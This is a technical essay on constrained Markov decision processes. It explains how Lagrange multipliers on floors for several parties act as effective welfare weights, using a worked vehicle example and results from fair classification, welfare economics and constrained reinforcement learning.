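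In 1974, Yacov Haimes and Warren Hall used multipliers in planning water resources, where a project has to serve several purposes. Their method optimises one objective, sets limits on the others and treats each limit's multiplier as a trade-off rate, the amount of the first objective lost per unit gained in another. The planners then ask the decision-maker how worthwhile each trade is. This keeps the rate at which the system can exchange two goods separate from the decision-maker's opinion of the exchange.

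### Equal base weights and one floor

In the first task, all the base weight was on A. Suppose instead that the designer gives each of the four parties a base weight of 1. Without floors, Go and Remain again has the highest total, 17, and A gets nothing. The designer therefore adds a single floor, V_A ≥ 4.

There are two ways to give A more. Replacing Go and Remain with Always Stay lowers the total by 3 and gives A 10 more, a loss of 0.3 per unit A gains. Replacing it with Go and Return lowers the total by 6 and gives A 4 more, a loss of 1.5 per unit. The best policy therefore uses the first option, combining 40% Always Stay with 60% Go and Remain. Under this policy, the vehicle chooses Stay with probability 4/7 at the Depot and always remains once it reaches the Far site. The values are 4 for A, 1.8 for B, 4.8 for C and 5.2 for D.

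The multiplier is the cheaper price, λ_A = 0.3, so the effective weights are 1.3, 1, 1 and 1.

| Policy | V_A | V_B | V_C | V_D | Sum, equal weights | Sum, weights 1.3, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Stay | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 17 |
| Go and Return | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 12.2 |
| Go and Remain | 0 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| Best with V_A ≥ 4 | 4 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 15.8 | 17 |

Under equal weights, the floor lowers the highest achievable total from 17 to 15.8. This loss of 1.2 comes from giving A 4 units, each of which lowers the total by 0.3. Under the effective weights, the constrained policy scores 17, the highest score any policy can reach.

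The weight of 1.3 depends on what the vehicle can do for the others as well as on the floor. Suppose C's reward for Remain rises from 16 to 20. Go and Remain then has a total of 19, and moving to Always Stay lowers the total by 5 for every 10 that A gains. A's multiplier rises to 0.5 and its effective weight to 1.5, although the designer has changed neither the base weights nor the floor. Effective weights therefore change with the problem, unlike Harsanyi's weights, which belong to a ranking of outcomes that is fixed before anyone knows which outcomes are available.

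### Scale, reference party and units

Only the ratios between effective weights affect which policy is best, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The scale of the weights depends on how the designer writes the objective. If the designer maximises the average of the four values instead of their sum, every base weight falls from 1 to 0.25 and A's multiplier falls from 0.3 to 0.075, so A's weight is still 1.3 times everyone else's. A multiplier of 0.1 with base weights of 0.25 is therefore a larger relative increase (40%) than a multiplier of 0.3 with base weights of 1 (30%).

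Making the weights add up to 1 removes the scale. In the example, this gives A 0.302 and each of the others 0.233. The others had 0.25 before, so they appear to have lost weight, although the floor changed only A's weight. Dividing by the weight of a reference party instead avoids this effect. A good reference party has a positive base weight and no floor, so its effective weight stays at the base weight when other parties' floors change.

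In the first task, A is the natural reference, but the designer could choose another. Suppose the designer maximised C's value and required A and B to receive what they got before, 5.25 and 3. The best value for C would be 2, as before, and both multipliers would be 8/7. Dividing the original weights of 1, 1 and ⅞ by ⅞ gives these multipliers for A and B and a weight of 1 for C. D cannot serve as the reference because its effective weight is zero.

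The multipliers also depend on the units of value. In the first task, B's multiplier is 1 unit of A's value per unit of B's. If B's value is measured in units ten times finer, B's floor rises from 3 to 30 and its multiplier falls to 0.1. The policy does not change, and the product of multiplier and floor is still 3. If A's value is measured in units ten times finer instead, the objective and the multipliers of B and C become ten times as large.

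Comparing multipliers is therefore meaningless until their units are fixed. B's multiplier of 1 is larger than C's ⅞, but the change to B's units reduces it to 0.1, which is much smaller. If B also has a base weight, that weight must change by the same factor, since leaving it at 1 would make each new, smaller unit count as much as an old one.

There are ways to make the multipliers unit-free, but each has a drawback. One is to express them as percentages. Raising B's floor by 1% lowers A's best value by 0.57%, and raising C's floor by 1% lowers it by 0.33%. These percentages don't depend on units, but they do depend on where zero is. Adding a constant to B's rewards and shifting its floor to match would change B's percentage but not the policy or the multiplier.

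Another way is to measure each party's value as a share of the range it could attain. B's value runs from 0 to 6 and C's from 0 to 8. At the current rates, raising B's value over its full range would lower A's value by 6 units, and doing the same for C would lower it by 7, so C has the larger weight by this measure.

*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when such ranges are used to rank outcomes, the ranking of two outcomes can depend on the costs of a third. In its example, two outcomes tie after each person's costs are divided by that person's range, but changing only a third outcome's costs alters the ranges and breaks the tie.

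Hall and colleagues also set out which comparisons a weighted sum presupposes. They start from three axioms:

- if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the social ranking must too
- the ranking of two outcomes depends only on how people fare in those two
- small changes in people's costs cannot abruptly reverse a strict ranking

If units gained by different parties are also comparable, weighted sums are the only functions that satisfy the axioms. If each party's scale is arbitrary, so that one party's costs can be rescaled independently of the others', the only rules that satisfy the axioms always follow a single party's preferences. The usual solution is to relax the second axiom, measure each party's gain from a fixed benchmark outcome and multiply the gains. Economists call this the Nash rule, and rescaling one party's costs does not change how it ranks outcomes.

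Finding the policy in the first task doesn't require comparing the parties, because the task maximises only A's value and states each party's guarantee in that party's own units. Interpreting 1 and ⅞ as the importance of B and C does require comparing the parties.

### Which requirements give usable weights

A floor on a party's value can only add to that party's weight, because its multiplier is never negative. More generally, a linear requirement on the parties' values has the form Σ g_j V_j ≥ c, where the numbers g_j are fixed, and its multiplier λ changes party j's weight by λ g_j. If every g_j is zero or positive, no weight falls below its base level. If g_j is negative and λ is positive, party j's weight falls, possibly below zero.

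| Requirement | Effect of its multiplier λ | Can a weight become negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Party i receives at least b | adds λ to i | No |
| The average of a group of n receives at least b | adds λ/n to each member | No |
| Party i receives at most b | subtracts λ from i | Yes |
| Party i receives at most d more than party j | adds λ to j, subtracts λ from i | Yes |
| Party j receives at least half as much as party i | adds λ to j, subtracts λ/2 from i | Yes |

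A requirement may also concern something other than a party's value, such as a cap on the vehicle's fuel consumption. Its multiplier is then a penalty per unit of fuel and doesn't change anyone's weight.

Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse two requirements that spread weight in less obvious ways. Under the first, each person must accept a loss if society gains enough. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets how much public spirit is required. At 0, the requirement is an ordinary floor at the person's welfare in some reference outcome. As the parameter rises, more of the multiplier goes to the whole population's weights, in proportion to the base weights, and less goes to that person's weight. All the additions are non-negative.

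The second requirement protects everybody else from one person n by limiting how far the average welfare of the others may fall below a reference level. The paper's formula puts a minus sign in front of person n's preferences, but it also raises the weight on the whole population, and for person n the two changes cancel exactly. Person n therefore loses influence relative to the others but never gets a negative weight. For example, if four people each have a base weight of 0.25 and the multiplier on this requirement is 0.3, the weights of the other three rise to 0.35 and person n's stays at 0.25.

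A limit on the gap between two parties behaves differently. Suppose parties E and F each have a base weight of 1, and the available policies are mixtures of two outcomes. One gives E 10 and F 6, and the other gives each of them 5. Without restrictions, the designer chooses the first, for a total of 16. If E may receive at most 2 more than F, the best permitted policy mixes the outcomes equally, because the first has a gap of 4 and the second has none. E then receives 7.5 and F receives 5.5.

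Both parties are worse off than before the limit. Moving from the second outcome to the first raises the total by 6 and the gap by 4, so the multiplier is 6/4 = 1.5. F's effective weight is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and E's is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. With these weights, both outcomes and every mixture of them score 10. Because E's weight is negative, lowering E's value while holding F's fixed would raise the weighted sum.

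Maximizing a sum with non-negative weights, at least one of them positive, cannot produce values of 7.5 and 5.5, because 10 and 6 would always score higher. A gap limit does not always make both E and F worse off. If the first outcome gave F only 2, the gap would be 8 and the total 12, and the same limit would produce values of 6.25 and 4.25. The multiplier would be 2/8 = 0.25, with weights of 0.75 for E and 1.25 for F. In that case the limit lowers E's value and raises F's, which is presumably what the designer wanted. A floor for F would give the same kind of protection without the risk of making both worse off. In the original case, the first outcome already satisfies a floor of 5.5 for F, so nobody loses anything.

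### Parity constraints in classification

Classifiers that decide who receives a good can show the same effect. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, study constraints under which a group average, such as the rate of favourable decisions among people who deserve one, can differ by at most ε between two social groups. A smaller ε is a stricter standard of fairness. Hu and Chen measure each group's welfare by the number of its members who receive a favourable decision.

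Hu and Chen prove two results for support vector machines, which separate the two labels with a flat boundary. Starting from any optimal classifier with a nonzero ε, the constraint can be tightened so that the old decisions weakly Pareto dominate the new ones, meaning neither group gains. For some classifiers the domination is strong, and both groups lose. Hu and Chen illustrate the findings on the Adult dataset of census records. The classifier's objective is accuracy, but replacing it with the groups' total welfare would not be enough to rule out such losses, since E and F both lost under a designer who was maximising that total.

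Hu and Chen also infer welfare weights from a classifier's decisions. They ask which weights would lead a planner to make the same decisions when dividing a limited amount of a good to maximise a weighted sum of utilities. At the planner's optimum, an extra unit must add the same amount to that sum whoever receives it, so each person's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility. Negishi's weights have the same reciprocal form.

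These implied weights are always positive, even when another classifier would leave both groups better off. This is because the planner can hand out only as many favourable decisions as the classifier did. If the classifier handed out too few, so does the planner, and the weights do not reflect the inefficiency. The effective weights for E and F do reflect it, because the identity compares the chosen policy with all attainable policies, not only those with the same number of favourable decisions.

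Yes-or-no decisions raise a further difficulty. Hu and Chen adapt their argument to them by replacing the marginal gain with the gain from a favourable decision. Every favourable decision then adds the same amount to the planner's sum, whoever receives it, so the planner is indifferent between all ways of distributing the same number of them. These weights are therefore consistent with the classifier's choice of recipients but don't explain it.

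### Curved welfare functions

A designer may want the importance of a party's gains to depend on how well off it already is. Let W(V_1, …, V_n) be a smooth, concave welfare function, which typically gives a smaller increase for each further unit to the same party. If the designer maximises W subject to floors, party i's effective weight is

∂W/∂V_i + λ_i

with the derivative taken at the optimal values. The optimal policy maximises the weighted sum with these weights over all policies. If some policy had a higher weighted sum, mixing in a little of it would raise W plus the floor terms Σ λ_i (V_i − b_i), and the optimal policy already makes that quantity as large as possible.

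Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* that maximising a concave, bounded-slope welfare function of the parties' values is a convex programme over occupancy measures. They do not include floors, but floors are linear constraints on the occupancy measure, so adding them keeps the programme convex.

Suppose the vehicle's designer maximises log V_A + log V_C, the logarithm of the Nash rule with a benchmark of zero, and ignores B and D. Without floors, the best policy mixes Always Stay equally with Go and Remain, which gives A a value of 5 and C a value of 4. The weights are the derivatives, 1/5 for A and 1/4 for C. Now add a floor of 8 for A. The mixture shifts to 80% Always Stay, and C's value falls to 1.6. The derivatives become 0.125 for A and 0.625 for C. The multiplier of A's floor is 0.375, and adding it to A's derivative gives effective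 weights of 0.5 for A and 0.625 for C.

A's weight is 0.8 times C's before and after the floor is added. Both policies lie on the same edge of the triangle, along which A gains 10 for every 8 that C loses, so a point inside the edge is optimal only if A's weight is 0.8 times C's. The floor makes A better off and C worse off, which lowers A's derivative and raises C's. The multiplier is the amount that must be added to A's derivative to bring it to 0.8 times C's: 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.125 = 0.375. With a curved welfare function, the multiplier alone does not measure how much a floor has changed a party's weight, because the floor also changes the derivatives.

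Some welfare functions have kinks where the derivative does not exist. The egalitarian function, which scores an outcome by its worst-off party, has one wherever two parties tie for worst-off. Cousins and colleagues describe a problem with two beneficiaries and two actions, each of which gives 1 to a different beneficiary. The best policy chooses between the actions with equal probability. At that tie, the welfare function allows any pair of non-negative weights that add up to 1, but only equal weights make both actions optimal. If a third action gives ⅔ to each beneficiary, the best policy always takes it, and any weight between ⅓ and ⅔ for the first beneficiary makes that action optimal.

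The formula with derivatives also assumes that W applies to expected values. Hall and colleagues distinguish this from the expected welfare of realised outcomes. Suppose two people must do a task twice between them, at a cost of 10 each time to whoever does it. Each person's expected cost is 10 whether they take turns or toss a coin each time. A rule based on expected costs therefore ranks the two methods equally, even though the coin may leave one person with a cost of 20. A rule based on realised totals ranks taking turns higher, but occupancy measures over the original states do not contain enough information to apply it.

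Hall and colleagues study model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first and then plans again. In their simulation of an electricity grid, they reduced the capacity of the lines serving three consumers. When the controller minimised the plain sum of costs, its plans placed nearly the whole burden on the affected consumers, while plans under the Nash rule and the worst-off rule spread it across everyone. This pattern did not hold once the controller replanned after each step. Under the worst-off rule, the affected consumer with the largest load bore an even larger burden than under the plain sum. Total cost was 13% higher than under the plain sum with the worst-off rule and 4% higher with the Nash rule.

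Hall and colleagues call for a theory of how the multipliers depend on the derivatives of the chosen welfare function, and they do not know whether the behaviour resulting from repeated planning still optimises that function. The vehicle's calculation shows this dependence for a single plan, where the multiplier supplies whatever weight the derivatives do not. But each new plan has its own derivatives and multipliers, so the weights can change at every step, and a single set of weights may not describe the controller's behaviour over a whole run.

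## Why the weights alone may not return the policy

Even with the correct effective weights, an ordinary MDP solver that maximizes the weighted sum without the floors may not return the constrained policy. In the first task, the weights are 1 for A, 1 for B, ⅞ for C and 0 for D. Since V_A = 10 − V_B − ⅞ V_C for every policy, all policies score 10 and the solver may return any of them, including Always Stay, which gives B and C nothing.

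A policy that maximizes the weighted sum also solves the constrained problem whose floors equal the values that policy achieves. Always Stay is optimal when the floors for B and C are both 0, Go and Return when they are 6 and 0, and Go and Remain when they are 3 and 8. The same weights correspond to all three sets of floors.

Going from floors to weights is less informative, because other policies may tie with the constrained optimum. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state this as an inclusion: the set of constrained optima lies inside the set of weighted-sum optima, and the two sets need not be equal. For any policy in the larger set,

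Σ w_i V_i = P(b) − Σ λ_i (V_i − b_i)

A weighted-sum optimum solves the constrained problem exactly when it meets every floor and gives no surplus to a party whose multiplier is positive. In the first task, Go and Remain meets every floor but gives C a surplus of 6. C's multiplier is ⅞, so this surplus reduces A's return by 5.25, which is all A could have received while meeting the floors.

### Ties are normal

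In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári calls it the scalarization fallacy to assume that solving the MDP whose reward is the weighted sum is enough to solve the constrained problem. That MDP, like every MDP, has an optimal deterministic policy. If solving it were enough, every constrained problem would have a deterministic solution, and many do not. When the constrained optimum has to randomise, it must therefore have the same value in the weighted-sum MDP as at least one deterministic policy, and so must every mixture of the two.

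He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with probability 1/3, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does, so she can't work out how to play from Bob's strategy. But unless she also plays each move with probability 1/3, Bob can gain by changing his strategy. If she always plays rock, for example, he can switch to paper. In a CMDP, the multipliers correspond to Bob's strategy. If the vehicle always stays, B is 3 short of its floor, and raising B's multiplier lowers V_A + Σ λ_i (V_i − b_i) without limit. Under the coin-tossing policy, B and C have no shortfall and D has a surplus, so no choice of multipliers brings that expression below 5.25.

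Adjusting the weights does not help, because a small change breaks the tie in favour of a corner:

| Weights for A, B, C | Always Stay | Go and Return | Go and Remain | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.875 | 10 | 10 | 10 | any |
| 1, 1.01, 0.875 | 10 | 10.06 | 10.03 | Go and Return |
| 1, 0.99, 0.875 | 10 | 9.94 | 9.97 | Always Stay |
| 1, 1, 0.88 | 10 | 10 | 10.04 | Go and Remain |

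A 1% error in one weight changes A's value to 4, 10 or 0, never to 5.25. A designer can therefore know the weights very accurately and still get a policy very different from the intended one.

The weights alone sometimes do return the policy. *ReLOAD* (2023), which proposes a learning algorithm for CMDPs, notes that a fixed combination of rewards can work when a threshold is close to the highest or lowest value a policy can reach. For example, suppose the only floor is B's and it is set at 6, the most B can get. Go and Return is then the only best policy for any multiplier above 1. More generally, the weights return the policy whenever a single policy maximises the weighted sum, and that policy is then deterministic.

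### A task that no weights describe

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which an agent monitors three regions, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must move to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or go back to R0. It has to spend as much time as possible in R0 while spending at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2. Time is measured as a long-run average, without discounting.

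The agent solves the problem by choosing each of the two available actions with probability 1/2 in every region, since it then spends a third of its time in each. Suppose instead that the two requirements become rewards of λ₁ and λ₂ per step in R1 and R2, alongside a reward of 1 per step in R0. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the best policy spends half its time in R0, the most possible. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the best policy stays in R1 forever, and likewise for λ₂ and R2. If λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, every step earns 1, so all policies are optimal.

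The multipliers of this problem are (1, 1). They correctly measure the tradeoff, since requiring a little more time in R1 reduces the time in R0 by the same amount. But they don't help a solver choose a policy, and finding the right one among the maximisers is as hard as solving the original problem. No other reward for each state and action would single out the solution either, because some deterministic policy would always be among the best. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current region always leaves R0 in the same direction, so it cannot keep visiting both R1 and R2.

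### Recovering the policy

The most direct remedy is to solve the constrained problem's linear programme, which gives both the shares x and the multipliers. A designer who has only the multipliers can still use them to narrow the search, and the binding floors may then determine the mixture, as B's and C's do in the first task.

The linear programme also limits how much the policy must randomise. Some optimal solution is at a corner, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of rows. With n floors, there is therefore an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states, a result that *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* takes from Altman's book. The example has two flow equations and three floors, so it has five rows. D's surplus is one of the five positive variables, which leaves four for the shares, and the coin-tossing policy uses all four. However, the programme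 needs the transition probabilities and one unknown for every state and action, and neither is available in usable form when a problem is large enough to need a neural network.

A second remedy is to mix policies that an ordinary solver can find. With a single constraint, two deterministic policies are enough, each optimal for a weighted sum. *Age of Information Analysis for Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (2020) uses this result to schedule transmissions on shared radio frequencies. A mix of 40% always Stay and 60% Go and Remain solves the task with equal base weights and one floor for A. The first task has two binding floors and needs three policies.

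If the policies come from a learning algorithm, the designer can average all the policies the algorithm passes through during training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that this means averaging the policies themselves, not the parameters of the networks that represent them, since a network with averaged parameters can behave quite differently. They consider this impractical because the designer would have to store every set of parameters.

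Their own remedy is to add the multipliers to the state. In training, the agent learns a policy whose inputs are the ordinary state and a list of multipliers, and which maximises the weighted reward for whatever multipliers it receives. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In use, the multipliers start at zero, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, and each multiplier then changes according to

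new λ_i = max(0, λ_i + η · (required average − average received in those steps))

where η is a step size. A requirement that has fallen behind gains weight until the policy attends to it. The multiplier is a form of memory, because it is proportional to the accumulated shortfall as long as it stays above zero.

On the monitoring task, the policy switched abruptly between leaving R1 at once and staying in it. In the paper's plot, the agent did not spend a third of its time in R1 in any single ten-step round, but its average over all the rounds was a third. In a harder version, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a continuous area. All 100 test runs, each 200,000 steps long, met the requirements.

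Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages in each run meet the requirements with probability one, and that the expected objective is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size and B is the largest gap between a reward and its required level. They assume that some policy exceeds every requirement and that the average received in each round is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value. In the small monitoring task, B is 2/3 and the experiment used η = 0.5, so the formula allows a loss of up to 1/9 when the best value is 1/3. A smaller step size reduces the allowed loss but makes the multipliers respond more slowly.

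The theorem concerns long-run averages, and floors on discounted values behave differently. The vehicle's first step carries half the total weight, so a multiplier that rises after B has had a bad start comes too late to help in that run. It could help only across many runs, if the multipliers carried over from one to the next.

When two parties want a particular pair of values on a flat part of the Pareto boundary, Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, suggests slightly changing their utility functions. This would make the boundary curved, so that weights could pick out a single point. In the vehicle example, subtracting (V_B − 3)² + (V_C − 2)² from the weighted sum similarly gives 10 at the coin-tossing policy and less everywhere else. But the new objective is not linear in the shares, so an ordinary MDP solver cannot maximise it.

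### One lottery or many coin tosses

The mixture of 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4 can describe two procedures. In one, the designer picks a policy at random before the vehicle moves and follows it for ever. In the other, the vehicle randomizes at every step. Both procedures have the same occupancy measure, so they give each party the same expected value: 5.25, 3, 2 and 3.375 for A to D. They are therefore equivalent with respect to the floors, although the parties can tell them apart.

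Under the lottery, B has a 3/8 chance of never receiving anything, which is the chance of drawing the policy "always Stay". C's chance of never receiving anything is 3/4, because only the policy "Go and Remain" benefits it. If the policy instead randomises at each step, the chance that B has received nothing after ten steps is 1 in 1,024.

The second procedure still doesn't guarantee B its floor in every run. B receives 6 whenever the vehicle moves, which happens with probability 1/2 at each step, independently of earlier steps. The steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, like the digits of a binary fraction, so B's value in a single run is spread evenly between 0 and 6. It falls below 3 in half of all runs. Under the lottery, it falls below 3 in only 3/8 of runs, but in those runs it is zero. Which procedure is better for B depends on whether the frequency or the size of the shortfalls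 matters more.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) shows that a policy can maximise the welfare of expected returns while its expected welfare of realised returns is zero. The lottery comes close to this extreme if welfare is measured as the product of A's and C's values. Their expected values are 5.25 and 2, which gives a product of 10.5. But either A or C gets nothing in every run, so the realised product is always zero.

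Another drawback of coin tosses is that the vehicle must keep randomising indefinitely. *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* (1995) proves that an optimal policy exists that randomises only up to some step and is then deterministic and stationary, so that its actions depend only on the current state. Randomising adds at most as many actions as there are constraints.

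### When the policy may not randomise

Some designers will not accept randomised decisions. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* describes a website on which a die decides what each customer sees, and notes that pseudorandom numbers would make the decision reproducible but not easier to justify. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) mentions a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

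In the first task, Go and Remain is the only stationary deterministic policy that meets the floors, so A's best value drops from 5.25 to 0 if the designer rules out randomised policies. The dual bound stays at 5.25 because, for any multipliers, the dual uses the highest weighted sum that a policy can reach, and a deterministic policy always reaches it. The multipliers 1 and ⅞ then correspond to a policy that the designer has ruled out.

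The multipliers also no longer give the rate at which A's best value changes as the floors move. Lowering B's floor from 3 to 2.9 does not help A, because Go and Remain is still the only feasible choice. Raising it to 3.1 leaves no feasible policy. A's best value now changes in jumps as the floors move, and its slope is zero between jumps.

Peng and colleagues give an example in which no set of weights selects the outcome a designer may want. A taxi can spend a shift serving neighbourhood 1 for rewards of (3, 0), serving neighbourhood 2 for (0, 2), or serving both for (1, 1). For (1, 1) to have the highest weighted sum, the second weight must be more than twice the first and also smaller than the first, which is impossible. If lotteries were allowed, choosing between the first two options with equal probability would give expected rewards of (1.5, 1), which is at least as good for both neighbourhoods.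 But that lottery never serves both neighbourhoods on the same day, so it doesn't help a designer who wants that.

Finding the best deterministic policy is also hard. *Constrained discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000), by Eugene Feinberg, proves that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof uses the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. The points become states, the links become actions, and each departure from the starting point earns a reward of 1. With N points, a deterministic policy earns a discounted total of exactly 1/(1 − γ^N) if and only if it returns to the start every N steps, which means it follows such a route. Setting both a lower and an upper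 bound on the total at that value turns the search for a route into a constrained decision problem. A randomised policy can reach the same total by mixing shorter and longer loops, so it doesn't have to follow such a route.

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* gives an approximation method that avoids this difficulty. *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* reduces the exact problem to a mixed-integer programme.

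Memory can replace part of the randomness. If the vehicle goes out, remains for one step, returns and then stays at the Depot permanently, the values are 2.75 for A, 3.75 for B, 4 for C and 3.875 for D. These values meet all the floors, and no fixed schedule that meets them gives A a higher value. In the monitoring task, an agent that repeats the loop R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2 spends exactly a third of its time in each region, and it only has to remember its place in the loop.

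Continuous problems can avoid the gap. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) relies on a result of Feinberg and Piunovskiy that deterministic policies are sufficient for these problems under an additional assumption. Intuitively, if the process almost never returns to exactly the same state, the policy can use small differences in state in place of random choices.

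### Different discount factors

So far all the parties have shared one discount factor. Suppose instead that one party discounts at 1/2 and another at 0.9, each with an effective weight of 1. At step 0, a unit of reward counts 0.5 for the first party and 0.1 for the second. At step 3, it counts 0.0625 for the first and 0.0729 for the second. The patient party's relative weight keeps growing, so the best action in a given state may depend on how much time has passed. No fixed reward for each state and action describes this objective.

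The linear programme fails for a related reason. Shares of time depend on the discount factor, so a single policy now has two sets of shares, x and y. Both must imply the same action probabilities in every state, so x(s,a)/x(s) = y(s,a)/y(s), where x(s) and y(s) are the state's total shares. This condition is not linear, because it multiplies unknowns together. Feinberg's paper shows that finding the best stationary policy is then NP-hard, even if the policy may randomise.

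Effective weights still exist if the designer allows every policy, including those that depend on time and on an initial lottery, and some policy exceeds all the floors. Lotteries make the set of attainable values convex, so multipliers exist and the constrained optimum maximises the weighted sum. This optimum is difficult to compute. *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* proves that an optimal policy again becomes deterministic and stationary after some step, but its linear programming method gives only approximate solutions.

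Stationary policies may also fall short in other common variations. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies constraints that apply to parts of a process. With these constraints, policies that depend on history can do strictly better than any stationary policy, and finding even a nearly optimal stationary policy is NP-hard. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) considers undiscounted problems in which the objective and the constraint are probabilities of reaching different targets. The best action depends on which target the process has already reached, and a stationary policy is sufficient again if the state includes this information.

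### Different beliefs

Parties may also disagree about how the world works. Critch considers Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting the cake gives each only 20.

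A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities after seeing the cake cannot reproduce this. If Alice's share of the total weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it splits the cake. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever its colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 there is a tie, but however the robot breaks it, one of them expects no more than 20.

Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. Fixed weights are therefore enough when the parties make their agreement. As observations arrive, however, the robot must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to them. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and had assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the cake looking red, a red cake changes the ratio of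 their weights to 0.9 to 0.1, which is enough to give Alice the whole cake. Parties with the same beliefs assign the same probabilities, so their relative weights never change and Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum is correct.

The same applies to a multiplier. Suppose the robot maximises Alice's expected utility by her beliefs, with a floor of 22.5 for Bob's expected utility by his. The best policy gives Alice the cake if it looks red. If it looks green, the robot tosses a coin between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob. Alice expects 28, and raising Bob's floor by one unit would lower that by 2/9. The multiplier is therefore 2/9, and when they make the agreement the effective weights are 1 for Alice and 2/9 for Bob. Once the cake looks red, Alice's weight is about 40 times Bob's, and once it looks green, Bob's is twice Alice's. An observer who infers the weights from what the robot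 does with a green cake will therefore get a very different ratio from the one in the agreement.

Critch interprets the arrangement as a bet that both sides are glad to make. The bet requires each side to know what the other believes and still disagree. If Bob had evidence that Alice lacked, she might prefer to trade for it, perhaps by accepting a lower weight. Either of them might also gain by misreporting a belief, a problem Critch lists as unsolved.

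## Whose minimum binds, and who pays for it

The multipliers 1, ⅞ and 0 correspond to floors of 3 for B, 2 for C and 3 for D. If B asks for a higher minimum, the designer needs to know how far B's floor can rise before the multipliers change, and which parties besides A would lose. The designer can find the first from the optimal value P(b), which is A's best value for a given list of floors b, and the second from the policies that attain it.

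### The shape of P(b)

Raising a floor can't increase P(b), because every policy that meets the higher floor also meets the lower one. P(b) is also concave, by the mixing argument in the proof of zero duality gap, so each further unit increase in a floor reduces P(b) by at least as much as the one before.

The slope comes from the dual programme, in which the floors appear only in the objective. Multipliers and state values that are optimal for floors b therefore remain feasible in the dual for any other floors b′. They still give a valid upper limit there:

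P(b′) ≤ P(b) − Σ λ_i (b′_i − b_i)

Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use this inequality for policies that may miss their thresholds by a stated amount. If floor i alone rises by a small ε, P falls by at least λ_i ε, so the slope to the right is at most −λ_i. If floor i alone falls by ε, P rises by at most λ_i ε, so the slope to the left is at least −λ_i. Where the two slopes are equal, both are −λ_i. At a kink they differ, and several multipliers are valid.

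*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same result for caps on costs, where the slope is +λ_i. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) also uses the multipliers to relate changes in cost budgets to changes in the optimal reward.

The inequality holds for changes of any size, so the current price bounds the effect of a large change. Raising a floor lowers A's return by at least the price times the increase, and lowering it raises A's return by at most the price times the cut. At B's price of 1, a floor of 4.5 would leave A with at most 3.75, and A actually gets 3. Abolishing B's floor would give A at most 8.25, and A actually gets 7.5. Someone who relies on the current price will therefore underestimate A's loss from a much higher floor and overestimate A's gain from abolishing one.

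### Raising B's floor

With C's floor at 2 and D's at 3, A's best value depends on B's floor as follows.

| B's floor | A's best value | Multipliers of B, C, D | Floors with a positive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.75 | 7.5 | 0, 5/4, 0 | C |
| 0.75 to 3.75 | 8.25 − b_B | 1, 7/8, 0 | B and C |
| 3.75 to 4.8 | 12 − 2b_B | 2, 0, 2 | B and D |
| above 4.8 | no feasible policy | | |

If B has no floor, the best policy is 75% Always Stay and 25% Go and Remain. The trips that C's floor requires also give B 0.75, so a floor of up to 0.75 for B doesn't change the policy. As B's floor rises above that, the designer replaces Always Stay with Go and Return, which lowers the values of both A and D. When B's floor reaches 3.75, D has fallen to its own floor of 3. Beyond that point the designer also has to add Go and Remain to keep D at 3, and A loses 2 for each unit that B gains. When B's floor reaches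 4.8, the vehicle never stays at the Depot, and any further gain for B would push D below its floor.

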